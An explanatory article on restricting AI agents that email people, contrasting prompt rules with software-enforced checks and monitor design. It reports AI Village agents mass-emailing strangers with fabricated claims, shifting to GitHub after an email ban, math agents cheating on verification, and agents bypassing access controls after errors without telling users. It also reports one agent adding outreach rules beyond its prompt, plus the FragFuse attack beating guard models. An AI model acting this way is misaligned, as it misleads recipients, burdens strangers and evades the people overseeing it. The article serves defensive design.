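# Hard constraints and written policies for AI agents that contact people

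## What external actions are, and two ways to limit them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model chooses. Many of these actions stay inside the systems of whoever runs the agent, such as correcting a phone number in a customer database. Others, such as sending an email, publishing a public post or making a payment, reach people who had no part in setting the agent to work.

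The operator, the person or company that deploys an agent, can limit its external actions in two ways. One is a written policy, a rule in words that takes effect only if the agent follows it. For example, the operator can put "do not email anyone twice a day" in the agent's instructions. The other is a hard constraint, a limit that software outside the agent enforces. To enforce the same rule this way, the operator can use a mail service that looks up each recipient and refuses to send a second message that day. The service blocks the message whatever the agent concludes, even if the agent has never seen the rule.

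### The path of one email

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists sending an email among the actions a model can describe but only a tool can perform. A tool is ordinary software that the operator makes available. The model "never runs anything on its own"; it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software acts on it.

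Suppose an online shop runs an agent that deals with late deliveries, and a parcel for a customer named Berg has missed its date.

1. The shop's software sends the model a request. It contains the shop's instructions, the task, and a list of tools with the inputs that each one takes. One of them sends email.
2. The model replies with a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call has an identifier, the name of the tool and the inputs, which here are Berg's address, a subject line and the body of the message. Nothing has left the shop yet.
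3. The shop's software reads the call and runs the email tool, which passes the message to a mail provider.
4. The provider sends the message on to Berg and reports back that it has done so.
5. The software adds this report to the earlier exchange and sends the whole of it to the model, which either proposes another call or finishes.

The loop goes round for as long as the model keeps proposing calls.

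A written policy acts in steps 1 and 2. It is part of the text that the model reads, and it influences which call the model writes. It cannot affect the call after that, because the email tool does not receive the shop's instructions. A hard constraint acts in step 3, when software checks the call before it reaches the mail provider. The place in the software where this check happens is the enforcement point. If the call fails the check, the tool does not run, and the model receives a refusal instead of a confirmation.

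*Agent guards for Google ADK*, a guide from the security vendor Arcjet, includes a worked example with a check at this point. The agent can read a client's record, including personal details, and can send email. Arcjet's software inspects the recipient and message body that the model has chosen before the mail provider receives either.

A hard constraint can also act earlier, in step 1, by changing what the model is given to work with. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an operator who denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. If the operator denies only certain uses, the tool stays available but those calls fail. For the shop, removing the email tool would prevent first messages as well as second ones, so a rule about frequency needs the check in step 3.

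### Who counts as an external party

An external party is a person or organisation outside the system that neither runs the agent nor gave it the task. An external action is one that affects an external party.

Other definitions draw the boundary around machines. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, has a label for tools that deal with "external entities". Its maintainers say the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment, and can be anything beyond a company's own network or anything beyond a single computer. The label covers tools that bring data in, such as web search, as well as tools that send it out, such as email. Another Model Context Protocol (2026) page describes a proposal to create a separate label for tools that send data out by email, upload or publication. That narrower category is much closer to what matters here, because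 an agent affects a company far more by writing to its staff than by reading its website.

Roles make a better boundary than networks. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic separates "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should consider without taking orders from them. If an agent negotiates a price on someone's behalf, the person on the other side is a third party. Anthropic wants the model to be honest and considerate towards that person, but not to represent them.

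The operator's own customers count as outsiders, though their case is less clear than that of strangers. They chose to deal with the shop, gave it their addresses, and in some cases ticked a box to receive news. But agreeing to hear about an order doesn't mean agreeing to any number of messages an agent may generate, and customers have no more control over the agent than strangers do. *AI agents in your CRM*, a page by Zero, which sells software for managing customer relationships, also treats customers as outsiders. The agent updates records by itself, but a person must approve anything that "leaves your workspace and reaches a customer".

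Berg can be either the person who gives the agent its task or an external party. If she opens the shop's chat window and asks the agent to email her a receipt, she has given it the task, and the receipt is not an external action. But if the agent sends her a discount code the next morning because the shop told it to, she is an external party. Software can only approximate this difference. Nylas, which provides email accounts for agents, lets operators write separate rules for replies and new messages, and it tells them apart by whether the message belongs to an existing thread. That is a usable proxy, though a reply in an old thread can be as unwanted as a new message.

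### Why these actions form a class of their own

The operator decided to use an agent and accepted that it would sometimes make mistakes, but the recipient did not. Berg cannot read the agent's instructions, change its settings or switch it off. She can block the sender or complain, but only after a message has arrived.

Zero bases its whole division of work on the fact that a sent message cannot be taken back. If the agent logs a phone call under the wrong customer, someone can correct the record, but nobody can unsend a bad email. Zero sells the approval step it recommends, so its view of how much approval a business needs deserves some caution. But the difference is real, and it also matters in work unrelated to sales. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) consider how to use language models in regulated software development. A database can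 cancel a half-finished change and return to its earlier state, but a chain of calls to outside services often has no such mechanism. They therefore conclude that an operator must check an irreversible action before it runs, isolate it, or compensate for it afterwards where that is possible. They support this conclusion with a design argument and a worked example, not measurements.

Compensation works better for some external actions than for others. A refund largely repairs a mistaken payment. The operator can delete a public post, but people who have already read it may remember it. The obvious compensation for an unwanted email is an apology, but that means sending the same person another email.

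An agent's messages also take up other people's time. If an agent sends a pointless message to 5,000 people and each spends ten seconds on it, together they lose nearly 14 hours, and the operator isn't charged for any of it. The operator does face some consequences, such as complaints, lost customers or a mail provider that starts to treat it as a spammer. But these come late and reflect only part of the harm, so they do little to discourage pointless messages.

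Repetition makes all of this worse. A clerk who had to write 5,000 messages by hand would get tired, and would probably start to question the task within the first hundred. An agent just runs the same loop again for each message. Messages can also be repeated unintentionally, without anyone making a bad decision. If the email provider sends Berg's message but its confirmation gets lost on the way back, the model sees an error and may sensibly try again, so Berg gets the same message twice. The Model Context Protocol has a label for tools that are safe to call again with the same inputs, and software that uses the protocol is supposed to assume that a tool without the label is not safe to repeat.

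External actions can still be useful. Berg, for example, probably wants to know that her parcel is late. But for these reasons, an operator cannot rely on noticing an error and correcting it afterwards, as people do with most mistakes inside their own systems.

### What each kind of limit depends on

Anthropic writes in the Claude Code documentation, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." It explains that a user's instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

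A written policy can fail because the model ignores it or because the model lacks the information it needs to follow it. The model works from the text in the current request. If the agent emails Berg at nine and the shop starts a fresh run at three for some other purpose, the new request won't mention the morning's email unless the shop's software includes it. An agent trying to follow "do not email anyone twice a day" may then email Berg again and break the rule without knowing it. A mail service that enforces the limit using its own record of sent messages avoids both problems, since every run of the agent sends mail through it and the model cannot ignore a refusal.

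A hard constraint must be written in terms that software can test. Software can easily test "no second message to this address today", but an operator who wants "do not pester people" has to give the agent that instruction in words and hope it uses good judgement. The check must also cover every way the agent can take the action. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code to a shared server, does not catch the same command written with an extra option in the middle. Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the check. In their own setting, Mandl and colleagues require that the conditions for accepting an agent's work "remain outside the agent's control", so they restrict the agent's access to the tests used to judge its code.

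The two kinds of limit work together, and most advice recommends both. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, argue for combining traditional deterministic controls, which always give the same answer to the same input, with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. For the shop, this would mean both telling the agent about the daily limit and enforcing it. An agent that knows the limit can put everything Berg needs into one message, rather than using that message on a trivial update and being refused when it later has something important to tell her.

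Some mechanisms resemble hard constraints but aren't quite hard constraints. The labels in the Model Context Protocol, for example, only describe a tool, and a careless or dishonest supplier can describe it wrongly. The protocol's maintainers say that labels "aren't enforcement", but software that does enforce rules can use them as one source of information. For instance, it can block tools that reach the outside world once an agent has read private data.

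The "semantic policy engine" in Google Cloud's agent platform is harder to classify. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes the engine as comparing each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with plain-language rules before the call runs. Like a hard constraint, the engine is outside the agent and can block a call the agent tries to make. But unlike counting messages, applying plain-language rules requires interpretation, which can be wrong.

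### "Policy" and "hard constraint" in other people's usage

Neither term has a settled meaning, and the two best-known uses run almost exactly opposite to the definitions above.

Vendors usually use "policy" to mean something that software enforces. A Nylas policy is a group of settings that can include a daily email limit for each account, and the company's servers apply it whatever the agent does. Google Cloud describes "runtime policy engines" as guardrails external to the agent. Lecture slides from UT Austin show that in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the setting that determines which actions must pause for a human decision is called "approval_policy". All of these are hard constraints as defined here, or parts of the systems that apply them.

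Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term "hard constraints" for a short list of things the model should never do, such as help to build weapons capable of mass casualties, no matter who asks or how good the argument sounds. They are hard in the sense that no operator or user can lift them. But they depend on the model's own disposition to refuse, which Anthropic tries to instil through training, and no separate program would stop the model if it decided otherwise. In that respect they are closer to written policies, though far more deeply ingrained than a sentence that a shop adds to its instructions. The permission rules in Claude Code, another Anthropic product, would still hold if the model decided otherwise, but Anthropic does not call them hard constraints.

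From here on, "written policy" means a rule that depends on the agent's compliance, and "hard constraint" means one that works whether or not the agent complies, regardless of what vendors call them. A constraint is "hard" only for the agent. The operator who set it can still change it, for example by raising a maximum of one email a day to five.

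## How written policies steer an agent, and how often they fail

A written policy affects an agent only as part of the text that the model reads before each action. Because developers train models to follow instructions, a model that has read "do not email anyone twice a day" will usually not propose a second email to the same person that day. But the text also includes the task, earlier messages, pages the agent has opened and its own notes, all of which can affect the next action.

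### What the rule competes with

The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, shows what this text looks like in a working system. Each agent has a computer with internet access and a Gmail account, and since April 2025 the agents have pursued open-ended goals such as organising an event or selling merchandise. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* lists the parts of the prompt, the text an agent gets before each action. Staff write a description of the agent's situation and tools, along with a reminder of the current goal. The agent writes its own memory. The rest is a record of recent chat messages, the agent's latest actions, and its thoughts as it took them.

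Every prompt includes the rules in the section that staff write. A rule posted in the group chat eventually drops out of the recent history, and after that it stays in the prompt only if the agent has copied it into its memory. Every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write down whatever it chooses to keep and start a new session. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them.

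Staff also tailor prompts to the weaknesses of particular models. Gemini agents kept making the same mistakes, so staff added reminders to their prompts, including "NEVER make more than one tool call in a response". The capital letters emphasize the word, but they can't prevent an agent from making a second call.

### Ordinary ways for a rule to fail

An agent may lose track of a rule during a long run, so the rule can fail even if nobody attacks the agent and it never decides to disobey. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how repeated summaries keep an agent's conclusions but drop the reasons and doubts behind them, so that later sessions treat the conclusions as settled. Suppose the shop's agent notes that Berg has complained and wants no more emails about her parcel. Two summaries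 later, the note may read "Berg: complaint resolved", and the agent, with no record of her request, may email her again.

Agents can also start following their habits instead of their instructions as a run goes on. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that this happened with agents from several companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 neglected the goals that staff had set and worked on spreadsheets for weeks.

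An agent may follow the wording of a rule but miss its purpose. For example, if a shop forbids sending a second email to the same person, the agent could send a text message instead without breaking the rule as written.

Agents can put a goal ahead of a written rule, especially when success depends on a score. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepMind had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved. Every agent's prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit, but the newsletter's headline still refers to "DeepMind's cheating math agents". OpenAI's August 2026 report on how its agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face describes a similar conflict between solving an impossible task and staying within the limits of the evaluation.

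Or the operator may never have thought of the case, so the agent has only its goal and its general training to rely on. The Village's trouble with email began this way.

### The AI Village emails

In autumn 2025, staff told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for, and the Claude agents started emailing non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to promote it. A later goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which the agents also promoted by email. AI Digest, the site that documents the Village, says the game's marketing campaign came to more than 120 emails.

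Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

The agents also built on each other's errors. Only one NGO, Heifer International, answered the emails about the benefits tool, and both of its replies were rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over the next few dozen emails, the agents turned this into a claim that Heifer was using the tool. In one email, which Kozobarich quotes, an agent claimed that the tool had cut manual screening time by 90%. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, yet it later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Its memory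 contained both the rejection and the supposed validation.

A rule against lying might not have helped much, because an agent can only follow it if it notices that what it is writing is false. The Claude agents' reasoning about these emails showed little sign that they noticed. Tekofsky reports that the project later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so.

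GPT-5 sent seven emails with some of the same made-up claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones, and o3 sent none. The agents that sent fewer emails weren't necessarily more honest, since most of the Claude agents in the puzzle campaign were accurate at first and became less so after five to ten emails. Tekofsky thinks it plausible that GPT-5 would have done the same if it had sent dozens.

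The agents had no rule about contacting strangers. The Village's co-creator later said that the team hadn't really considered what to do about such emails and should probably have changed the prompt at that point.

### Acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025, staff gave the agents a new goal for the week, which was to do random acts of kindness, as many "and as wonderful" as they could. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly chose to send thank-you emails to software developers and educators.

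AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives a day-by-day summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 emails and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The agents had counted 118 acts by the end of Christmas Eve and 157 by the end of Christmas Day. The summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business. Staff had asked for evidence of appreciation, but the agents worked out a strict procedure for proving that each email had been sent, which was much easier to do.

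One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed how Opus 4.5 sent it in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Four log entries over six minutes record the agent finding his address, typing a subject line, typing six paragraphs of thanks, and pressing send. The agent then checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It does not consider in any of these entries whether Pike would want the email.

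Pike posted a furious complaint online, adding, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received. The developer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness.

Willison argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and he objected mainly to letting them email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. In a reply that Willison added to his post, the Village's co-creator said that staff had updated the prompt to forbid unsolicited emails and had also messaged the agents telling them not to send any.

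A new rule on 26 December barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped their campaigns at once and began preparing contributions to other people's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within 40 minutes, staff had to forbid that too, including comments. The agents may have read the first rule narrowly, or the rule may not have covered GitHub. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a developer who didn't want a thank-you email may not want an unrequested code change either.

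The agents stopped again. They spent the rest of the day writing a guide to requested acts of kindness and building a website where people could ask for help. They asked staff to approve the site, and when no answer came, they wrote handover notes for the next session. So the written policy worked quickly once it existed and covered the right channels.

### What later runs showed

In March 2026, staff asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that within half an hour the agents had opened more than 20 issues, which are public requests or comments, on other agents' GitHub projects. People usually maintain such projects and read the issues. A rule against unsolicited messages to humans doesn't make clear whether an agent may write to another agent where humans will see the message.

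The following month, staff introduced a tool that let agents request approval for unsolicited outreach. AI Digest records that a bug lost all of the first day's requests and that staff fixed it the next day. According to Binksmith, an agent must specify the recipient and the content, and staff approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Staff built the system because agents often overestimated that value or didn't think about it at all. Agents can still reply to people who wrote first, and contact outside AI agents, without approval.

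This puts a human decision between the agent and the recipient, as Willison had wanted. But it depends on the agent following an instruction to ask for approval, and if staff refuse, the agent only gets another instruction telling it not to go ahead. Binksmith describes no block on the Gmail accounts themselves, so the arrangement is still a written policy, with a person's judgement attached. To make it a hard constraint, staff would need the mail service to refuse any new message that lacked an approval.

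Willison at first thought that staff should have cut off the agents' accounts instead of changing the prompt. He then realised that an agent with an open browser could register a free email account elsewhere, so the agents still needed some instruction.

The rules did change the agents' behaviour. During a 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents had rules against cold-contacting people, which Kozobarich reports made outreach harder. They put much of their effort into proving that the donation links were genuine. Neither she nor Binksmith counts how often agents broke the rules, so no failure rate is available for the Village. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so Tekofsky treats its events as showing only that a behaviour can happen, not how common it is.

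### Rules that software could have checked

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how agent software divides its rules between those it asks the model to follow and those it enforces. In 40 popular open-source systems, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the personal assistant OpenClaw, they found 496 "call sites", places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. They listed all 5,017 constraints that the programs placed on what the model receives, how the request is worded, or which replies the program accepts. Many were mundane, such as a required format.

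They sorted the constraints by how firmly the program holds them:

- A prompt-only constraint appears in the request, and the program never verifies that the model complied.
- With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one.
- A capability-bound constraint can't fail, because the model has no means of breaking it.

For the shop, a prompt-only constraint would be an instruction to the agent not to email Berg twice, which is a written policy. The mail service could instead refuse the second email, or the shop could give the agent no email tool at all. Both of these are hard constraints.

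Programs enforced 78% of all the constraints, but for 67% of the 1,617 that belonged to the request itself, they only relied on the model to comply. Some of this is expected, because code can't check an instruction to reason carefully. But code can always check 268 of the constraints that programs left to the model, such as the maximum length of a list. These 268 were spread across 27 of the 40 systems. For example, TradingAgents, which analyses financial markets, prompts a model to choose at most eight indicators by their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

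Compliance with the Village's capitalised request for one tool call per reply is also easy to check. SWE-agent, a programming agent in the study, does enforce one action per reply in code, but only for replies in one format.

Weng and colleagues found that programs relied on requests alone almost as often where more was at stake. Where the model's output could decide what the program did next, or could run as code, 20.5% of constraints were prompt-only, compared with 22.1% elsewhere. Nearly half of all outputs were of this higher-stakes kind, and in 73% of those cases no person saw the output before it took effect.

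To find constraints that programmers had forgotten, which counting the existing ones can't reveal, the researchers used four AI agents that each saw different information about a call site. The first described what the call site had to achieve, without copying the code's method. The second saw only that description and worked out which constraints were necessary. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it contained, and the fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, in full or by sample, and made 17,428 judgments with high agreement.

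By this standard, 63% of the necessary constraints were missing or inadequate. Only 26 of 492 call sites met all of their constraints, even though 82% had some check in code both before and after the call. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, shows how a call site can have checks and still fall short. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells the model to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

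These results complicate the case against written policies. In only 43 of the 1,697 shortcomings did a program rely on a prompt instruction where it should have used a check in code. Far more often, the code had a check, but it covered only some values or some paths through the program. Moving a rule from the prompt into code therefore helps only if the code checks the right values and paths.

Researchers identified 60 ways in which a shortcoming could cause real harm and triggered 38 of them. Some of the failures needed no attacker. For example, JARVIS, an assistant that picks other AI models to do its work, chose a model outside its list of candidates in all five test runs. A small code change stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and left no other route to it in 23. The researchers also tested three fixes that only labeled untrusted text in the prompt. One worked, another made no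 difference, and there was no measurable problem for the third to fix.

The list of expected constraints depends partly on judgement, and other analysts might have chosen slightly different ones. The live tests replaced each system's usual model with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, so they show that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur with the usual model. The 67% figure describes only what programs verify, and a model may well obey a rule that no program checks.

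### How small failure rates add up

Deliberate attacks can produce a large number of violations. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their deployment policies. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30. An ordinary customer isn't trying to make the agent misbehave, so the shop shouldn't expect a rate close to that.

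Even a very low failure rate matters for an agent that sends many messages. Suppose the shop's agent obeys the one-email rule on 99.9% of the occasions when it has a reason to write again. Over 5,000 such occasions, the shop should expect about five breaches. The probability of no breaches is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%.

The shop would probably not have discovered this risk in testing. If it had tried the agent on 100 such occasions before deployment, it would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no breach.

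This calculation treats each occasion as independent, but the Village's failures clearly were not. One agent's misreading of a rejection spread to the others through the chat and their notes, and then appeared in dozens of emails. If breaches cluster like that, the shop might see none for months and then many in one afternoon, so a long clean record would be weaker evidence than it seems.

### What written policies do better

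The Village's test of substantial value to the recipient, like "do not pester people", has to be left to judgement. Of the 38 code fixes made by Weng and colleagues, 15 were only partial, in some cases because the remaining problem also called for a judgement about meaning.

Written policies are also quick to change. On 26 December, staff at the Village extended a ban from email to GitHub in under an hour by sending a message. A rule such as "do not contact people who haven't contacted you" can apply even to channels the operator has never heard of, if the agent interprets it broadly.

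The trained dispositions behind a written policy also help prevent harm. Weng and colleagues failed to trigger 22 harmful mechanisms, 15 of them because the model, or a safety layer at the company serving it, declined to produce the dangerous output. They warn against relying on these refusals, because an operator who switches to another model may lose the protection without changing any code.

Newer models may follow instructions better. In the project's review of 2025, Tekofsky found that agents from the end of the year tended to be more truthful and stay on task longer than those from the beginning. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning its goals for spreadsheets. But an agent can also be too restrained. Over the summer of 2026, the Village's GPT-5.6 agents began to set themselves stricter limits on outreach than their prompts required. One filled its memory with rules against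 messaging anyone, although its goal then was to reach out to other AI agents. A shop agent that avoided pestering Berg in this way would also fail to tell her that her parcel was late.

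## What makes a limit binding

Moving a rule from the prompt into code is not enough to make it binding. Weng and colleagues found many checks that covered only some paths through a program, and a message that takes any other path goes out unchecked. In the early 1970s, computer security specialists faced the same problem of working out when people could rely on a check that a program might try to bypass.

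### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and it asked a panel of specialists how to do this safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer.

Until then, the main defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine. That doesn't stop a person who has a legitimate account, can write and run programs, and uses them to reach files above his clearance. An agent with an email tool is in a similar position, because the operator has already let it in and given it the means to act. It can cause trouble without being malicious, as the AI Village agents did through ordinary mistakes.

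The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do, and blocks anything the list doesn't allow. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the shop's version, the agent would have a row and each customer a column. Berg's cell would contain "send" in the morning and be empty once the agent had emailed her. Because her cell depends on what the agent has already sent, the monitor also needs a send record, the stored history of messages sent.

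Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a program can alter gives no protection against that program.
- It must always be invoked. If the operator exempts some program from the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

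The report applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to use the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, which left a way around the check. The operating system didn't qualify as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several teams had already broken into it.

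The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its email tool enforces the daily limit, but its order system automatically emails the customer whenever a delivery date changes. If the agent sends Berg an apology in the morning and corrects her delivery date in the afternoon, the order system sends her a second message without running the email tool's check.

Anderson also explains that attacking a system is a poor way to prove it safe, because a failed attempt shows only that one team didn't find a flaw. This is why the mechanism should be small enough for people to read it and reason about every case.

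Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of these, complete mediation, which they call the main foundation of such a system, is close to Anderson's demand that the check always run, but more detailed. They say the check has to work during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier answer. Reusing an answer is especially dangerous for a daily limit, because "the agent may email Berg" stops being true as soon as the agent emails Berg.

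Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They argue that this makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. Someone who can't do their work because a list of permitted actions is missing an entry will soon complain, but nobody may notice when a gap in a list of forbidden actions lets the system allow something it shouldn't.

This argument is a little weaker for messages to outsiders. If the shop's software wrongly refuses to tell Berg that her parcel is late, she won't know to complain, so the shop has to review refusals itself. Refusing by default still makes sense, because the shop can send a withheld message later but can't take back an unwanted one.

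### Four tests for an agent

For an agent that contacts people, these ideas lead to four tests:

1. Every route to the recipient passes through the check.
2. The agent cannot edit the rule or the send record.
3. The verdict does not depend on the agent's reasons.
4. If the software cannot complete the check, it sends no message. Engineers call this failing closed.

The number of ways around a limit depends mostly on what else the agent can do. Anderson thought that even the insecure computers of 1972 could safely run a database for users with different clearances, as long as those users could only submit queries, not write programs. Similarly, an agent whose only outside connection is the shop's email tool is much easier to limit than one with a browser or a command line. Willison worried that an agent in the Village could use its browser to register another email account.

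Even a single email service may give an agent more ways to contact people than the operator expects. The daily quota in Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits* covers messages that a program sends directly, drafts, mail from a connected mail program, and calendar invitations. If a limit didn't cover invitations, an agent could still reach Berg by inviting her to a meeting.

To find out whether the agent can edit the rule, one must check both its current permissions and whether it can change them. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, establishing that a user named O'Hara cannot open a certain file means checking whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who is allowed to change it, and so on. The log needs the same protection as the rule, because the shop's agent might be unable to change the number in "one email a day" but able to delete a line from the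 log that the check counts. The operator therefore has to make sure the agent cannot change the settings or the log, or get the passwords that control them.

The test about reasons follows from Anderson's demand for a mechanism that people can test completely. A check that enforces a daily limit needs only the recipient's address, the date and the send record. A programmer can test it on an address with no messages today, an address with one, a message just before midnight, and a few other cases. If the check also reads the agent's explanation of why a message is urgent, the possible inputs are endless, and an agent that is refused can try a different explanation. However, a check that ignores explanations also refuses messages that the agent has good reasons to send.

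The limit does not have to be secret. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that a mechanism should still work when everyone knows its design. The shop can tell the agent exactly how the check works, and the check will still block the second email.

Failing closed usually takes only a few lines of code, which are easy to overlook until something breaks. If the database with the send record is down, the program should refuse to send the email, but a carelessly written program may treat the lack of an answer as "no messages today" and allow it. Refusing without telling anyone causes another problem. When a Nylas account is over its daily quota, the agent can still create a calendar event, but Nylas skips the invitation without reporting an error. The agent may then proceed as if it had invited someone who never heard about the meeting.

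### Which rules suit this treatment

Some rules are too vague for any check to pass all four tests. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) gives a way to sort them. She surveyed what people who build AI applications call "policy" and how they try to enforce it.

Her framework classifies rules by how precisely they are defined, from strict to fuzzy, how firmly they are enforced, from hard to soft, and where in the application the enforcement happens. Hard mechanisms are deterministic, while soft ones rely on a model's output and so can't guarantee that the rule will be followed.

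Strict rules should be enforced by hard mechanisms, such as software that finds and removes US social security numbers by matching their pattern. Fuzzy rules often can only be enforced softly. Nobody has a deterministic test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, so Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best available for it. She also describes a middle option, in which a system breaks a complicated instruction into small steps, checks the model's work on each, and repeats the steps that fail.

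She warns against the "Pretty Please" region, where the rule is strict and a deterministic check exists, but the operator only asks the model to comply. Her main example is a programming agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access controls could have prevented this. She thinks people choose Pretty Please enforcement because it is easy. An operator can put any rule in a prompt, and every rule there looks enforced.

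Under this scheme, "do not email anyone twice a day" is a Pretty Please rule if it appears only in the agent's instructions. Weng and colleagues found programs leaving checkable constraints to the model, and those are Pretty Please rules too. "Do not pester people" is not one, because no deterministic check for it exists. Baracaldo doesn't object to putting a strict rule in the prompt as guidance, as long as the operator doesn't mistake it for enforcement.

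The framework is based on a survey and on argument, not on measurements of how often each kind of enforcement fails. It uses "hard" to mean deterministic, which is different from binding. A program that counts emails correctly but only logs a warning is deterministic, yet it stops nothing. A person who reviews each email is not deterministic, but their decision binds the agent if the mail service holds every message until they approve it. The framework helps an operator decide which rules to give to software, but the operator still needs the four tests to find out whether the software binds the agent.

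Baracaldo also cites some evidence that agents look for ways around obstacles. Jha, Triedman and colleagues gave agents ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with such an error, the agent did something dangerous, such as getting around an access control, and in over half of those cases it never told the user. The researchers simulated harmless errors, not refusals, so the figure doesn't apply directly to an email limit. But a refusal is also an obstacle to finishing a task, so a limit may also lead an agent to look for another route.

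### Where to put the check

An operator has six main places to put a limit on messages. One is a gateway, a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and passes on the ones it allows.

| Place | Information it works from | Who can change it | Tests it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The text in the current request | The operator, though summaries and later text can weaken it | None |
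| Trained behaviour | The same text | The model's developer, or the operator by switching models | None in full: the agent cannot retrain itself, but it counts from its own notes |
| Second model as judge | The proposed message and any context the operator supplies | The operator | Can pass all except independence from the agent's reasons |
| Code in the agent's own process | Calls that go through that code | The operator, and the agent if it can edit files or run commands | Ignores reasons and can fail closed; passes the others only if the agent has few other abilities |
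| Separate gateway | Tool calls from every agent connected to it | The operator, through an account the agent cannot use | All four, if the agent has no other route to the recipient |
| Mail provider | Every message from the account, whichever program sent it | The provider, and the operator within the provider's options | All four for email from that account, but it has no control over other channels |

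The prompt and the model's training can apply to channels that have no checks, but neither can stop a tool call once the model has written it.

A second model can detect things that a counter can't, such as rudeness. However, it reads text that the agent wrote, so the agent's wording can influence the result. Baracaldo advises against having a model guard itself, because the guard would have the same weaknesses as the agent. She adds that training can reduce a model's weaknesses, but a single model is still only one layer of defence.

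Using a different model doesn't remove the problem. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless material in the agent's long-term memory. In tests, it got past all three specialised model-based guards. The attack was deliberate, and a shop's judge would face much milder pressure. Even so, there is no reason to use a model to check whether Berg has had an email today when a database lookup can do it.

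Code in the agent's own process is the quickest real check to write. For example, a guide from Nylas includes a short function that every outgoing message is supposed to go through, and it stops sending after 50 messages in an hour. The function keeps its count in the program's memory, so the count goes back to zero if the program restarts, and two copies running at once can each send 50. The limit also works only if the agent has no other way to call the mail service.

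Nylas recommends combining such a function with rules on the account. The account has no hourly cap, so the function has to supply one. But the account rules run on Nylas's servers and check every recipient of a message, including those in the "bcc" field.

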